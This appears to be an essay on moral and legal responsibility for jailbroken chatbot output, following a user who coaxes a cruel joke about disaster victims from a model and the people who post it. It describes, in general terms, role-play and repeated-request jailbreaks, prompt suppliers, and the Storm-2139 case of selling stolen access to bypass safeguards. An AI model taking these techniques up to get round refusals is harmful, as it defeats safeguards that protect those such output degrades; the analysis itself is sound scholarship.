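Germani and Spitale, ethicists at the University of Zurich, argue that a prompt carries the user's values and intentions into the output, so it is never a neutral question. One of their five principles for responsible prompting is to avoid deceptive framing, which they say includes attempts to get round safeguards. Their main concern is misinformation, such as when a user tells a model to "demonstrate" that a treatment works and presents the result as an objective review. Ana's joke doesn't mislead readers about the facts, so that concern hardly applies to her. But their point about intention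 does, because people ask for the same vile joke for very different reasons.

Some users are just curious whether the model will write something offensive. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, told Metz in 2023 that most of what she saw was playful hacking, in a tradition that began with people tricking telephone networks in the 1950s. A curious user has little to answer for, especially if they stop once they find out. They could usually satisfy their curiosity by asking about an invented town instead of a real one.

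A tester wants to find a fault so that someone can fix it. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models treat some real groups differently from others, so an invented town may not be enough here. Testing justifies eliciting a few examples and reporting them to the company, but not collecting hundreds and telling nobody.

Ana wants the joke because she expects to enjoy it. Her aim gives her no excuse of the kind a tester has, but it doesn't require anyone to be hurt either. A person who elicits the joke in order to send it to a grieving family is worse, even before sending it, because they are already preparing to hurt someone. (An intention to publish isn't always bad, since a reporter may want to expose a fault.)

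Aims are hard to verify from outside, and they change. Someone who started out of curiosity may find the result so funny that they post it. A company that sees only the conversation has to guess at the user's aim from signs such as how many jokes they requested and whether they stopped after the first success.

### Can it be wrong if nobody else sees it?

If offence needs an audience, a joke that only Ana has read hasn't offended anyone. It might still be wrong for some other reason.

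Sexual images of real people are the strongest example of a private wrong. Bariach and colleagues found that most harms from AI images of recognisable people arise only when someone distributes the image, because the person who made it knows it is fake. A misleading picture of a politician, for example, does no damage to an election while it stays on its maker's computer. But the researchers treat sexual images as an exception, drawing on the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who describe exploiting a person's sexual identity for someone else's gratification as a harm to sexual privacy. Sexual images of children are another exception, and some countries punish people merely for possessing them. Legislators have also begun to act before images are distributed. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and a federal judge refused to block the ban, according to Law360's *Musk's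 XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

A person can be wronged without ever learning of it. A man who spies on his neighbour through her bathroom window wrongs her even if she never finds out. A generated image is a harder case, because it reveals nothing true about her body, and most people don't think a private sexual fantasy violates the person it is about. The philosopher Carl Öhman called this problem "the pervert's dilemma" in 2020. He argues that the wrong becomes visible only when we consider such images together, as part of the wider degradation of women. Images also differ from fantasies in a practical way, because they can leak.

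Little of this applies to Ana. Her joke is about real people, but it doesn't sexualise them or intrude on anything private. If she had asked for a sexual story about a named survivor, the argument about consent would apply almost as well as it does to a picture.

Philosophers have argued for longer about violent games. In 2009 Morgan Luck described the "gamer's dilemma". Most players see nothing wrong with murdering a character in a game but would be appalled by a game in which they molested a child, although neither act has a real victim. Either both acts are acceptable, both are wrong, or there is a difference between them that needs to be identified. Drawing on Aristotle, Matt McCormick proposed in 2001 that acting out cruelty is bad for a person's character. This is plausible for someone who spends every night eliciting abuse, but much less so for someone who elicits a single joke.

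Finding a joke funny seems to be weak evidence of what a person values. Ronald de Sousa argued in the 1980s that a person can't find a malicious joke funny without sharing some of the malice behind it, which would make Ana's laughter evidence of contempt she already had. But nurses and ambulance crews are well known for jokes that would horrify outsiders, and they don't generally despise their patients.

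At most, wanting the joke may reflect badly on Ana. That is a real criticism, but a milder one than saying she has wronged somebody, and the families have no claim against her for a joke that stays on her screen.

Her conversation with the model is also less private than it seems. OpenAI reserves the right to use conversations to improve its services and enforce its rules, and says that it monitors use, so an employee might conceivably read the joke. That is still far from publishing it, but a user who wants a text to stay entirely private would be safer with a model on their own computer.

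### What the companies' terms require

Ana has probably also broken a contract. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes acceptable use policies, which govern what users do, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model does. The two don't always match, so a model may refuse things that the rules for users don't clearly forbid.

For example, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban threats, harassment, defamation, non-consensual intimate content and "circumventing our safeguards", among other things, but don't mention jokes in bad taste. The terms of use also forbid bypassing safety mitigations. Ana's clearest breach is therefore getting round the refusal rather than obtaining the joke. If the model had written the joke when she first asked, OpenAI would have had to rely on vaguer wording, such as its general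 ban on harmful or abusive activity.

The ban on circumvention in effect turns every refusal into a rule for the user, including refusals the company would consider mistaken. OpenAI also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", so a well-meaning stranger who looks for faults breaks the rules too. The company took a different tone in 2023, when a spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI encouraged people to push the limits of its models, though it might warn, suspend or ban those who kept violating its policies. Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that "democratized red teaming", meaning testing by the public, was one reason for releasing the models.

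In its *Acceptable Use Policy*, Grok's maker, SpaceXSI, similarly forbids users of the model to circumvent safeguards, but it explicitly exempts members of an official testing team and anyone with written consent. It also warns in xAI's *Terms of Service* that Grok may respond with coarse language, crude humour or sexual content if users choose certain features or write to it in that way. A user who gets a crude joke from Grok by asking crudely may not have circumvented any safeguard.

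These companies state just as clearly that users are responsible for the output. OpenAI makes users responsible for their "Content", which it defines as both the prompt and the reply, and states that offensive output doesn't represent its views. X, the social network where many people use Grok, announced a similar rule in its *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). From January 15, 2026, users are responsible for what they create as well as what they post, including prompts and outputs. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, quotes the clause in its *X Terms of Service* (2026) record as covering anything "obtained or created through the Services". Under that wording, Ana would be responsible for the joke before she posted it.

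Such a clause is an agreement between the company and the user, written by the company, and the people whom the joke degrades never signed it. It can give OpenAI grounds to close Ana's account, but it can't determine how much blame the company deserves. OpenAI asks businesses and other organisations, but not individual users, to promise to cover its costs if someone sues over their output. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, the company's own promise to cover business customers for certain copyright and similar claims no longer applies if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

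Ana's breach of the terms is a fairly minor wrong. She agreed to them and knowingly broke them, so the company has a legitimate complaint. But someone who tricks a model into predicting a basketball result breaks the same rule, so the breach doesn't explain what is wrong with asking for a joke about dead people.

### People who supply the prompts

Ana may have copied her prompt from a supplier, meaning someone who gives others a way to get past refusals, whether or not they elicit anything offensive themselves. Suppliers don't choose the particular joke and may never learn of it, so they have less to do with any one output than Ana has with hers. But they can affect many more outputs. If 2,000 people copy a prompt from a forum and it works for one in ten, the supplier has helped produce 200 pieces of text.

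The best-known legal action against suppliers concerns a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often for payment; and users, who generated images with them. Customers received detailed instructions for producing forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. The sender of one email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single service had more than 3,500 users.

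The case was mainly about unauthorised access, however, rather than clever prompts. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the defendants used stolen customer credentials and custom software to break into its Azure OpenAI Service, where they generated thousands of harmful images. Microsoft relied on laws against computer hacking, the circumvention of copyright protection, trademark abuse and organised crime, and on two Virginia claims for interfering with its property and its contracts. It also sued seven alleged users. Four had made sexual images of celebrities. The other three did not appear to have generated anything that broke Microsoft's rules, and Microsoft was suing them only over how they got in.

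These are allegations, but they soon led the court to let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and some members began blaming one another. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later summary of its cases, records the seizure of the group's domains but no judgment against anyone.

The case is therefore a poor precedent for suing someone who only posts a jailbreak prompt, which requires no stolen password. For moral responsibility, what the Storm-2139 suppliers allegedly knew matters more. Someone who sells instructions for making sexual images of celebrities knows what the customers want, whereas someone who posts a general-purpose prompt can't tell whether the next person will use it to imitate Hemingway or to degrade the victims of a disaster. They can usually guess, though, that some people will use it to degrade others.

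A supplier who has found a weakness can often report it privately to the company, which gives the company a chance to fix it without revealing it to everyone else. Posting it publicly may be defensible if the company ignores the report, but the supplier then accepts some responsibility for foreseeable misuse. Likewise, if Ana keeps the joke to herself but posts the prompt that produced it, she has more to answer for than if she had shared neither, because strangers can now make their own jokes about the same town.

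## What the person who publishes the output answers for

Ben read Ana's joke about the disaster victims, laughed and posted it on social media. By that evening it had reached some of the bereaved families, who would probably never have known about it if he had kept it to himself.

### The argument from the audience

The case against Ben has four premises:

1. A joke offends people only if they come across it.
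2. Ben's post put the joke in front of people who were likely to find it offensive.
3. Ben chose to post it, and his choice was separate from Ana's choice to elicit it.
4. A person who chooses to do something, knowing that it will probably offend people, answers for the offence.

Ben therefore answers for the offence his post causes. The families can fairly expect him to apologise and take the post down. He should do so quickly, because deleting a post normally removes reposts made with the platform's repost function, but not screenshots people have saved.

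The first premise is nearly always true. A mother could be upset just to hear that a joke about her son exists, but somebody would have to tell her about it. The second depends on who sees the post. Ana also gave the joke an audience when she sent it to Ben, but he enjoyed it. The third would be false if a stranger had used Ben's account or if Ana had threatened him. Sending him the joke only gave him the opportunity to post it. The fourth is true because Ben had read the joke and knew about the disaster.

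The argument doesn't establish that Ben alone is responsible. It also doesn't establish how serious the offence is, and plenty of acceptable posts offend somebody.

### Feinberg's four tests

In *Offense to Others* (1985), the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a way to judge how serious an offence is. By offence he meant unpleasant states, such as disgust, shame and some kinds of anger, that someone else wrongfully causes. His offence principle holds that preventing such states is always a relevant reason for a law, though other reasons may outweigh it. Lawmakers must therefore weigh the offence against the value of the conduct. Feinberg was asking what the state may forbid, which takes more justification than blaming someone, but his tests also help in judging how much Ben has to answer for.

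The seriousness of an offence depends on how strong the feeling is, how long it lasts and how many people share it. Most strangers who read Ben's post will feel a moment's disgust, but a father who has just lost his daughter may remember it for years. Feinberg gave less weight to the reactions of unusually sensitive people, but almost anyone in the father's position would feel as he does. Feinberg also distinguished nuisances, such as a bad smell, from profound offences, such as mistreating a corpse, which people find wrong in itself and not just unpleasant to witness. A joke that degrades the newly dead is closer to the second kind. Offence also fades with time, and few people now mind a joke about the Titanic.

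Feinberg's second test is how easily people can avoid the offence. He imagined a bus passenger whose fellow passengers do one revolting thing after another, and who can escape only by getting off and arriving late. A social media feed is easier to leave than a bus, but readers have usually finished a short joke before they can decide whether to read it. Ben could make the joke easier to avoid by putting it behind a warning, or harder to avoid by adding the town's name as a hashtag, which would show it to residents looking for news of the missing.

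Consent also matters. People who follow an account known for cruel jokes have accepted the risk of seeing one, so their complaints count for little. The families did not accept that risk, and Ben's followers can't accept it for them.

The last test is how valuable the conduct is to the person and to everyone else. It also covers whether he could have done it elsewhere and whether he acted out of spite. Feinberg gave a lot of weight to the free expression of opinions. A bitter joke about officials who ignored safety warnings would express an opinion about who was to blame, and might be worth publishing even if some of the families hated it. Ben's joke only degrades the victims, and he could have got his laugh by telling it to a few friends who like that sort of thing.

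His post does badly on all four tests. The same joke would do much better in a private chat among those friends, because everyone there has agreed to such jokes and the families are unlikely to see it.

This doesn't settle whether the state should punish Ben. In *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, Simpson (2018) argues against Feinberg that regulating offence can make people quicker to take it, so a law against offensive conduct could increase the amount of offence. That is a good reason to be cautious about such laws, and perhaps about treating every tasteless post as an injury. It is a weaker defence of Ben, because the families' distress comes from their loss and not from a habit of taking offence.

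### Targets who never see the output

One objection is that some output, such as a sexual image of a real person, can wrong its target even if no one shares it. If so, publication can't account for everything wrong with it.

This is true, but the argument from the audience only concerns offence. The person who elicited the image has already done something wrong, and whoever publishes it does a further wrong, because the woman in it now has to live with other people having seen it. Bariach and colleagues cite research on deepfakes (realistic faked images or videos) finding that private individuals shown in sexual ones had trouble at work and in looking for jobs.

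The objection also doesn't show that the law should deal with Ana's private joke. In a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare sets for discussion, Feinberg poses a dilemma for anyone who wants to punish harmless conduct that nobody witnesses. They can appeal to the offence principle, though people who only know about the conduct usually have a weak claim to be spared it. Otherwise they are relying on legal moralism, the view that the law may forbid conduct simply because it is immoral. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg describes one drawback of that view. If the law forces people to avoid immorality, their own choices play little part in what they do, and they can hardly develop moral judgement. Ben can't use this defence, because many people saw his post.

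What Ben has done may be worse than the argument from the audience implies. Even if the families never see the post, and so take no offence, he has still encouraged strangers to laugh at their dead. The victims can't see it either, but Feinberg argued elsewhere that some of a person's interests, such as keeping a good name, survive their death.

The damage could be more concrete if the joke also falsely accuses a named survivor of causing the disaster. Neighbours might believe the accusation and avoid him without telling him why. If he does find out, he may have to deny it in public or spend weeks asking websites to remove it. Bariach and colleagues discuss this problem for faked images, drawing on the philosophers Regina Rini and Leah Cohen, who count forcing someone into an unwanted denial as a harm. Unlike the joke on Ana's screen, Ben's post would do this to the survivor.

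### When Ana wants the joke to spread

Another objection is that Ana may have wanted the joke to reach the public all along. Perhaps she chose Ben because he posts almost everything she sends him. It then seems unfair to attribute the offence to Ben, who only did what she had planned.

Ana's plan is a good reason to hold her responsible for the spread of the joke, but it doesn't excuse Ben, who read the joke and could have ignored it. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that responsibility is not a fixed amount, though people often think of it as one, so holding Ana responsible need not reduce Ben's responsibility. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither is only half responsible for his death.

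A change to the story shows that the same is true of Ben. Suppose that Ben asks a chat model an innocent question about the town and, because of some fault, it replies with the joke. Nobody set out to elicit it. If Ben posts it anyway, he makes the same choice with the same knowledge, and the families read the same words. He is no less responsible in the original story just because Ana behaved badly too. He may have less to answer for than someone who both elicited and posted the joke, but that is because he did less. (Money is different, because a court that orders compensation usually has a fixed loss to divide.)

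How much Ana answers for depends on her part in what Ben did. Philosophers disagree about what makes one person complicit in another's wrong. Christopher Kutz argues that people who intend to take part in a joint wrong are accountable for it, even if their own contribution makes no difference. He discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had not flown.

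Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, object that this blurs the difference between joining in a wrong and contributing to someone else's. In Lepora and Goodin's précis of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), people who literally cooperate in a wrong are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for the outcome. Complicity is a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. Lepora and Goodin express the blame for it, before considering any justification, as a function of four things:

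$$B = f(w, r, c, p)$$

Here $w$ is how bad the main wrong is, $r$ is how far the contributor is morally responsible for contributing, $c$ is the size of the contribution and $p$ is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The formula gives no numbers, but it is useful for comparing versions of the story.

If Ana posts the joke herself, she is responsible for all the offence it causes, as well as for getting the model to write it. She also has fewer excuses than most publishers, because she knows how she obtained it and had several chances to reconsider when the model refused.

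Suppose instead that Ana sends it to Ben, expecting him to post it. If they agreed on this beforehand, they are co-principals and each answers fully for the offence, although only Ben posted it. If they had no agreement, Ana is complicit, because she knew he would probably post it and she contributed a lot. Ben would have had no joke without her. She is nearly as much to blame as Ben if she hoped he would post it, and less if she just didn't bother to ask him not to.

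On Kutz's account, Ana might not be complicit at all if she merely didn't bother, because she didn't intend to take part in anything. Lepora and Goodin's view is more convincing here. Someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk friend doesn't intend a crash, but has clearly contributed to it if one happens.

Ana is much less to blame if Ben finds the joke on her laptop while she is out of the room and posts it without her consent. He answers for the offence, and he has also wronged Ana by publishing something private. Her prompts are still one of the causes of the post, but she isn't complicit, because she neither wanted nor expected anyone to publish the joke. She might deserve some criticism if she left it open on a shared office computer. If Ben adds her name, the families may be angry at her, and he should tell them that she never agreed to publish it.

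### Displaying the joke without endorsing it

Ben may protest that he only showed people what a chat model had written. Social media users often make a similar point by putting "a retweet is not an endorsement" in their profiles.

Marsili, in *Retweeting*, agrees with them up to a point. When someone reposts a claim without comment, readers normally assume that they agree with it. But unlike someone who has written "I agree", the person can deny that they agree without contradicting themselves, for example by explaining that they wanted to start a discussion. Marsili adds that many posts, such as a photograph of a kitten, contain nothing to agree with. He compares reposting to pointing at a billboard, except that a repost also creates a new copy for other people to see.

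Like the kitten, Ben's joke makes no claim that he could endorse, unless it includes the false accusation. Readers will conclude that he finds it funny if he adds a laughing face, and that he doesn't if he adds "this is vile". He has more to answer for if he adds the laughing face, because it adds his own contempt to the insult, though the families read the same joke in both cases.

A person can be responsible for spreading something without endorsing it. Frigerio and Tenchini (2023), in *Sharing*, compare sharing a post with photocopying a document and handing out the copies. People might do this because they agree with the document, want to mock its author or are being paid. Someone who is being paid may not have read the document and may not be expressing anything, but they still have some responsibility for distributing it. How much depends on what the document contains, how many copies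 they hand out and what they know about it.

Frigerio and Tenchini apply this to Donald Trump, who in 2015 reposted a claim that black people had killed 81 per cent of white murder victims. The true figure was about 15 per cent. Trump said afterwards that it was only a retweet and hadn't come from him. He was right that somebody else had made the claim, but he had distributed it, and by the photocopying comparison people are responsible for distributing what others wrote.

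Photocopying thousands of leaflets takes time and money, while sharing a post takes one click. Frigerio and Tenchini argue that this doesn't change the kind of act it is, since driving is also much easier than it was a century ago but is still driving. That seems right, but the ease does affect what we can infer about the person. Someone who spends a weekend handing out cruel leaflets is clearly more committed than someone who taps a button.

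A warning that hides the joke does more for readers than a disclaimer like "I don't endorse this", because it lets them decide whether to read the joke. A warning doesn't help much if a relative hears about the joke from a friend, and some people will click because of it. But Ben would have less to answer for if he had used one.

### What a screenshot leaves out

Philosophers who write about reposting mostly mean the built-in repost button. As Marsili points out, the platform copies the original post exactly and attaches the right name, so the user can't misquote it. Ben, however, is posting a screenshot, which he can crop and caption as he likes.

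Suppose that Ana's conversation contains four refusals, then an instruction to play a character who despises the town, and then the joke. Ben crops the picture to show only the joke and writes, "This is what the model thinks of the victims." The words in the picture are genuine, but his readers will think the model offered the joke in reply to an ordinary question. Ana showed that a persistent user can get past the model's refusal, which is worth knowing but is poor evidence that the model has any opinion about the dead.

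Leaving out failed attempts can mislead people even if the user didn't use role-play. A user may get an offensive joke only after sending the same plain request hundreds of times, but a screenshot of that reply looks the same as a screenshot of a reply to the first request.

Misleading people this way is a separate wrong from offending them. It mainly affects Ben's readers, who are left with a false belief, and the company, whose product looks worse than it is. It may also make things harder for the families, who now believe that a popular product mocks their relatives unprompted. An honest caption would be something like "A user got the model to write this after it had refused four times." That would correct the false belief but leave the joke as offensive as before.

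Publishing the whole conversation would be even more informative, but it would also give the jailbreak to everyone who saw the post. A general description of what Ana did is usually enough for someone in Ben's position, though researchers and journalists sometimes have reason to publish more.

Ben may not know that Ana coaxed the joke out of the model, for instance if she sent him a cropped screenshot. He still answers for the offence, because he could see how cruel the joke was. The false impression is mainly Ana's doing, though Ben is careless if he tells people what the model "thinks" without asking her what she typed. His mistake may even improve his motive, because if he believes the model produces such jokes unprompted, he has some reason to warn people, and the post has a value it would otherwise lack. But he could have given the warning without repeating the joke, and he should correct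 the post when he learns the truth.

### OpenAI's rules on sharing

OpenAI has rules about how its users present output to others. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* generally allows people to post their prompts and the model's replies on social media, but it sets conditions. Users should:

- review each output themselves before sharing it;
- attach their own name or their company's;
- make it clear that the content is AI-generated, in a way that nobody could reasonably miss;
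- share nothing that breaks OpenAI's content policy or "may offend others".

The policy also covers books and stories that people write with the model's help. Authors have to explain the part AI played, and a human must take "ultimate responsibility" for what they publish.

Parts of the text are clearly old. Its sample wording for authors refers to GPT-3, a model from 2020, and it warns users that they are dealing with a "raw model" whose biased replies OpenAI doesn't filter out. But OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page still lists the policy, and the terms of use that took effect on January 1, 2026 require users to comply with it. Under those terms, users must also check that output is appropriate before sharing it, and may not pass it off as human work. For people in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* make the policy part of the contract.

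The rules about names and labels are sensible. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) examines how social media changes people's reputational reasons for telling the truth, and lists anonymous and unaccountable sources among the features that matter. A person who posts under their own name risks their reputation if the post is misleading, and gives the families someone to complain to.

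The rule about offence is much too broad to be a guide to blame, because almost any joke may offend somebody. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the model may roast a balding professor who asks for it, but the professor would arguably break the sharing policy by posting the result where another bald man might be offended by it. OpenAI seems less strict with book authors, whom it "kindly" asks not to share output that may offend. Feinberg's tests are more useful because they distinguish the professor's joke at his own expense from one about people who have just died.

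Ben could meet the first three conditions and still break the last. Even then, OpenAI may have little power over him. If he has no account, he never agreed to the policy, and it isn't clear that the policy covers Ana's private message to him. The families' complaint against him doesn't depend on any contract.

### Carla's repost

Suppose Carla, who has 30,000 followers to Ben's 300, reposts the joke because she finds it funny. Her repost makes it available to a hundred times as many people as follow him.

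The joke was already public, but most of her followers hadn't seen it until she reposted it. She answers for the offence it causes them, and for adding her approval to the insult. Her repost doesn't reduce Ben's responsibility, because he first made the joke public and could expect some readers to pass it on.

If the joke includes the false accusation against a survivor, Carla has done something worse. *The Virtue of Epistemic Trustworthiness and Re-Posting on Social Media* describes reposting as a kind of credentialing, because people may trust a source that someone they know has passed on. Carla's friends might believe an accusation from her that they would have ignored from a stranger, so she should have either checked it or not shared it.

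Her contribution is much smaller if a million people have already seen the post, and her repost may reach nobody new. Kutz's account explains why she may still be at fault, since she has knowingly joined other people in mocking the victims. On Lepora and Goodin's formula, she fully shares Ben's purpose but contributes almost nothing, so she deserves a little blame.

Suppose Carla reposts the joke because it disgusts her. Her motive is decent, and she may be trying to defend the families. But as The Philosophers' Magazine's *Online Communication* points out, a retweet makes a post rank higher even if the user meant to express scorn. If she adds no comment, some of her followers may also think she approves.

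Adding a comment solves the second problem. Cousens (2023) argues in *Tweet Acts and Quote-Tweetable Acts* that when people quote a post with a comment of their own, the original words can perform new speech acts. Ben's joke can become evidence in Carla's complaint against him. Her followers will understand that she is condemning the joke, but they will still have read it, and some of them may be from the town.

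Carla doesn't answer for any contempt towards the victims, because she has expressed none. She may answer for exposing people to the joke unnecessarily. She could have written that Ben had posted a joke mocking the people who died, which would have been enough for her followers to understand the complaint. If she wanted the joke removed, she could have reported it to the platform.

Sometimes the exact words matter, for instance if Ben deletes the post and then insists it was harmless. Carla would be justified in showing the post, as long as she puts it behind a warning and covers the names of anyone it mentions.

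## How the law divides liability between eliciting and publishing

Ben's post can wrong the bereaved families without breaking any law. Ana's private prompting is lawful almost everywhere, except for sexual images of real people.

### What the law leaves alone

In the United States, the First Amendment protects most offensive speech, and there is no general exception for hate speech. The Supreme Court protected even highly offensive speech in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011). Members of the Westboro Baptist Church had picketed near the funeral of a marine who died in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". A jury awarded his father millions of dollars, but a federal appeals court reversed the award. The Supreme Court upheld the reversal because the signs mostly concerned public issues and the picketers stood on public land. Ben's joke has less to do with public issues, so his protection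 is somewhat weaker, but a family that sued him for causing distress would still find it hard to win.

Ana has some protection as a reader. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson argues that the First Amendment probably covers chat output, partly because users have a right to receive it. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law allowing the post office to withhold communist propaganda from people who had asked for it.

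Five kinds of speech are most likely to bring liability for offensive output:

- Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation.
- Incitement to hatred is a crime in Britain and Germany when it targets certain groups. US law punishes incitement only if the speaker means to produce lawless action that is imminent and likely.
- Sending a grossly offensive message is a crime in Britain, with no real equivalent in the United States.
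- Threats of violence are crimes in all three countries. In the United States, the speaker must at least have been reckless about whether the words would come across as a threat.
- Sexual images of a person who hasn't consented have their own statutes, which increasingly cover fakes.

Ana's joke about the disaster victims makes no factual claim, so it isn't defamatory. Families also can't sue for damage to a dead relative's reputation under English law or, generally, under American law. The joke could be defamatory if it falsely accused a named survivor of causing the disaster.

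### Publishing to one person

In defamation law, publishing a statement means communicating it to anyone other than the person it is about. Henderson and colleagues explain how this applies to chat models. If the survivor asks a model about himself and gets a reply accusing him of a crime, nothing has been published, because nobody else has read the accusation. If Ana asks and gets the same reply, the accusation has been published to her. If she then passes it on to Ben by text, by email or out loud, she publishes it too.

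So Ana can be liable for defamation even if only one person reads her message, and before Ben posts anything. Her private message would normally do less damage than his post, so a court might award less for it.

Under US law, someone who spreads a falsehood about a private citizen is generally liable only if they knew or should have known it was false. If the falsehood is about a public figure, they must have known it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Henderson and colleagues point out that these rules can leave nobody liable. A company may know that its model invents things without knowing about a particular falsehood, and a user who trusts the model may repeat that falsehood innocently.

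A user who coaxed the accusation out of the model is in a weaker legal position. If Ana told the model to invent a crime and accuse the survivor of it, she can't claim she believed the accusation.

### Four prompts about Brian Lee

Henderson and colleagues use four prompts to show how the user's wording affects liability. In each case, the model outputs the false claim that a man called Brian Lee committed a robbery.

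In the first prompt, the user asks the model for information about Brian Lee. The user supplies only the name, and the model produces a false factual claim. If anyone is liable for that reply, it is more likely the company than the user.

In the second prompt, the user asks what crimes Lee has committed. This is a leading question, since it assumes there were some, but the user is still asking for facts. Henderson and colleagues think the reply is probably a false factual claim here too.

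The third asks for factual support for the argument that Lee committed a robbery on a particular night in March 2023. They consider this ambiguous. The model may be supplying details for what amounts to a story, or inventing evidence for something the user believes. The user also supplied the accusation, including the date, and so can hardly blame the model for the idea if they later repeat it.

The fourth prompt asks for a story in which someone named Brian Lee commits a robbery. The user knows the story is fiction, so generating it doesn't defame Lee. If the user then forwards it without saying it is fiction, Henderson and colleagues think the user may be liable but the company shouldn't be, because only the user has presented the story as fact.

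Most jailbreaks that produce accusations are closer to the last two prompts. Suppose Ana asks the model to play a bitter villager, and the villager accuses the survivor of causing the disaster. Ana knows the villager is invented, and so does Ben if she sends him the whole conversation. The survivor would then struggle to show that either of them took the accusation as fact. If Ben posts only the accusation, captioned "Look what AI found out", the legal risk is mainly his, but much of it is Ana's if she cropped the conversation before sending it to him.

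Calling something fiction doesn't always prevent liability. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a California appeal court upheld a libel verdict against a novelist whose fictional therapist was recognisable as a real one. A story that uses a real survivor's name and a real disaster carries the same risk, particularly if readers can't easily tell which parts are invented.

### A user who ignored the warnings

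The best-known American ruling on defamation by a chat model concerned a false summary of a legal complaint. Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about gun rights, asked ChatGPT for the summary on May 3, 2023. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), it falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Riehl didn't believe the summary, but Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

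Judge Tracie Cason dismissed the case on May 19, 2025, as Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports. She reasoned in part that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could be inaccurate. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that Riehl admitted he hadn't believed the accusation.

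OpenAI had put much of the blame on Riehl. In an early filing, OpenAI (2023) argued that he had deliberately misused the tool, ignored its warnings and spread information he knew was false. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), it instead stressed that the output was obviously wrong and that Riehl had immediately confirmed the mistake. These are a defendant's arguments. The judge didn't have to decide whether Riehl was liable, because Walters hadn't sued him. Riehl never published the accusation in an article.

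The ruling is still relevant to people who elicit output, because anyone who jailbreaks a model to get an accusation has even more reason than Riehl to disbelieve it. The accusation is therefore unlikely to defame its target while only that person has read it. The legal risk begins when they show it to someone who might believe it.

At that point the warnings start to count against the user. Henderson and colleagues note that an effective disclaimer can increase a user's liability for repeating a falsehood, because the user had notice that it might be false. If Riehl had put the accusation on his website, Walters could have used ChatGPT's warnings as evidence against him. (Cason's decision is from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges.)

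### Section 230 and the person who passes it on

In traditional US libel law, repeating a libel counts as publishing it, and attributing it to someone else is no defence. Booksellers and news vendors, however, are liable only if they knew or had reason to know about the defamatory content.

Congress changed this for online statements in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Courts may not treat a "provider or user" of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from another "information content provider". The word "user" means that the section also protects individuals, although people usually discuss it as a protection for websites.

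The leading case on users' liability is *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 2006. Ilena Rosenthal received an article by Tim Bolen that accused a doctor, Timothy Polevoy, of stalking a radio producer, and she posted it in two online discussion groups. Polevoy argued that Section 230 should protect only passive users, not those who choose to post defamatory material. The court disagreed because choosing what to post is what a publisher does, and Congress had exempted users from liability for acting as publishers. Polevoy could sue only the article's original source.

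The judges admitted that protecting people who deliberately spread libels had "disturbing implications", but thought only Congress could change the rule. The New Hampshire Supreme Court similarly held in *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022) that Section 230 protected people whom a teacher had sued for retweeting an insulting post about her.

If Ana writes a false accusation herself and intends Ben to post it, *Barrett* probably protects both Ben and Carla. The survivor would have to sue Ana, who may have no money or be impossible to find.

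Section 230's protection has limits. *Barrett* describes an earlier federal case, *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a man emailed a website operator to accuse a woman of owning paintings that the Nazis might have stolen, and the operator posted the email. The appeal court held that Section 230 would protect the operator only if he should reasonably have thought that the sender meant it for publication. Under that rule, Ben would probably lose his protection if he found the accusation on Ana's laptop and posted it without asking her.

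Ben is also responsible for whatever he adds, such as a caption claiming that the accusation is true, because that is his own information. Cropping is less clear, because courts generally allow ordinary editing. But in a 2008 case against the website Roommates.com, a federal appeals court gave the example of an editor who creates a libel by removing "not" from a sentence saying that somebody did not steal something. Ben would be doing much the same if he cropped out the line in which Ana asked for fiction.

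Carlos Moreno, one of the judges in *Barrett*, would also deny protection to someone who conspires with the original source, for instance by having someone who can't pay damages pose as the author. This exception could cover an agreement between Ana and Ben, but it appeared only in his separate opinion.

### Who is the "other" when a model wrote it?

The law was simple to apply to Rosenthal because Bolen had written the article. If Ana posts the accusation herself, she may want to argue, as Rosenthal could, that somebody else provided it. The model doesn't qualify because an information content provider has to be a person or entity, so the obvious candidate is the company.

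That argument is fairly strong if Ana used the first of the Brian Lee prompts. Henderson and colleagues think Section 230 will often fail to protect companies, because their models create new content and don't just pass on other people's. If the company created the accusation, then Ana got it from "another" provider, and she would be protected for posting it, as Rosenthal was. She might be protected even if she suspected it was false.

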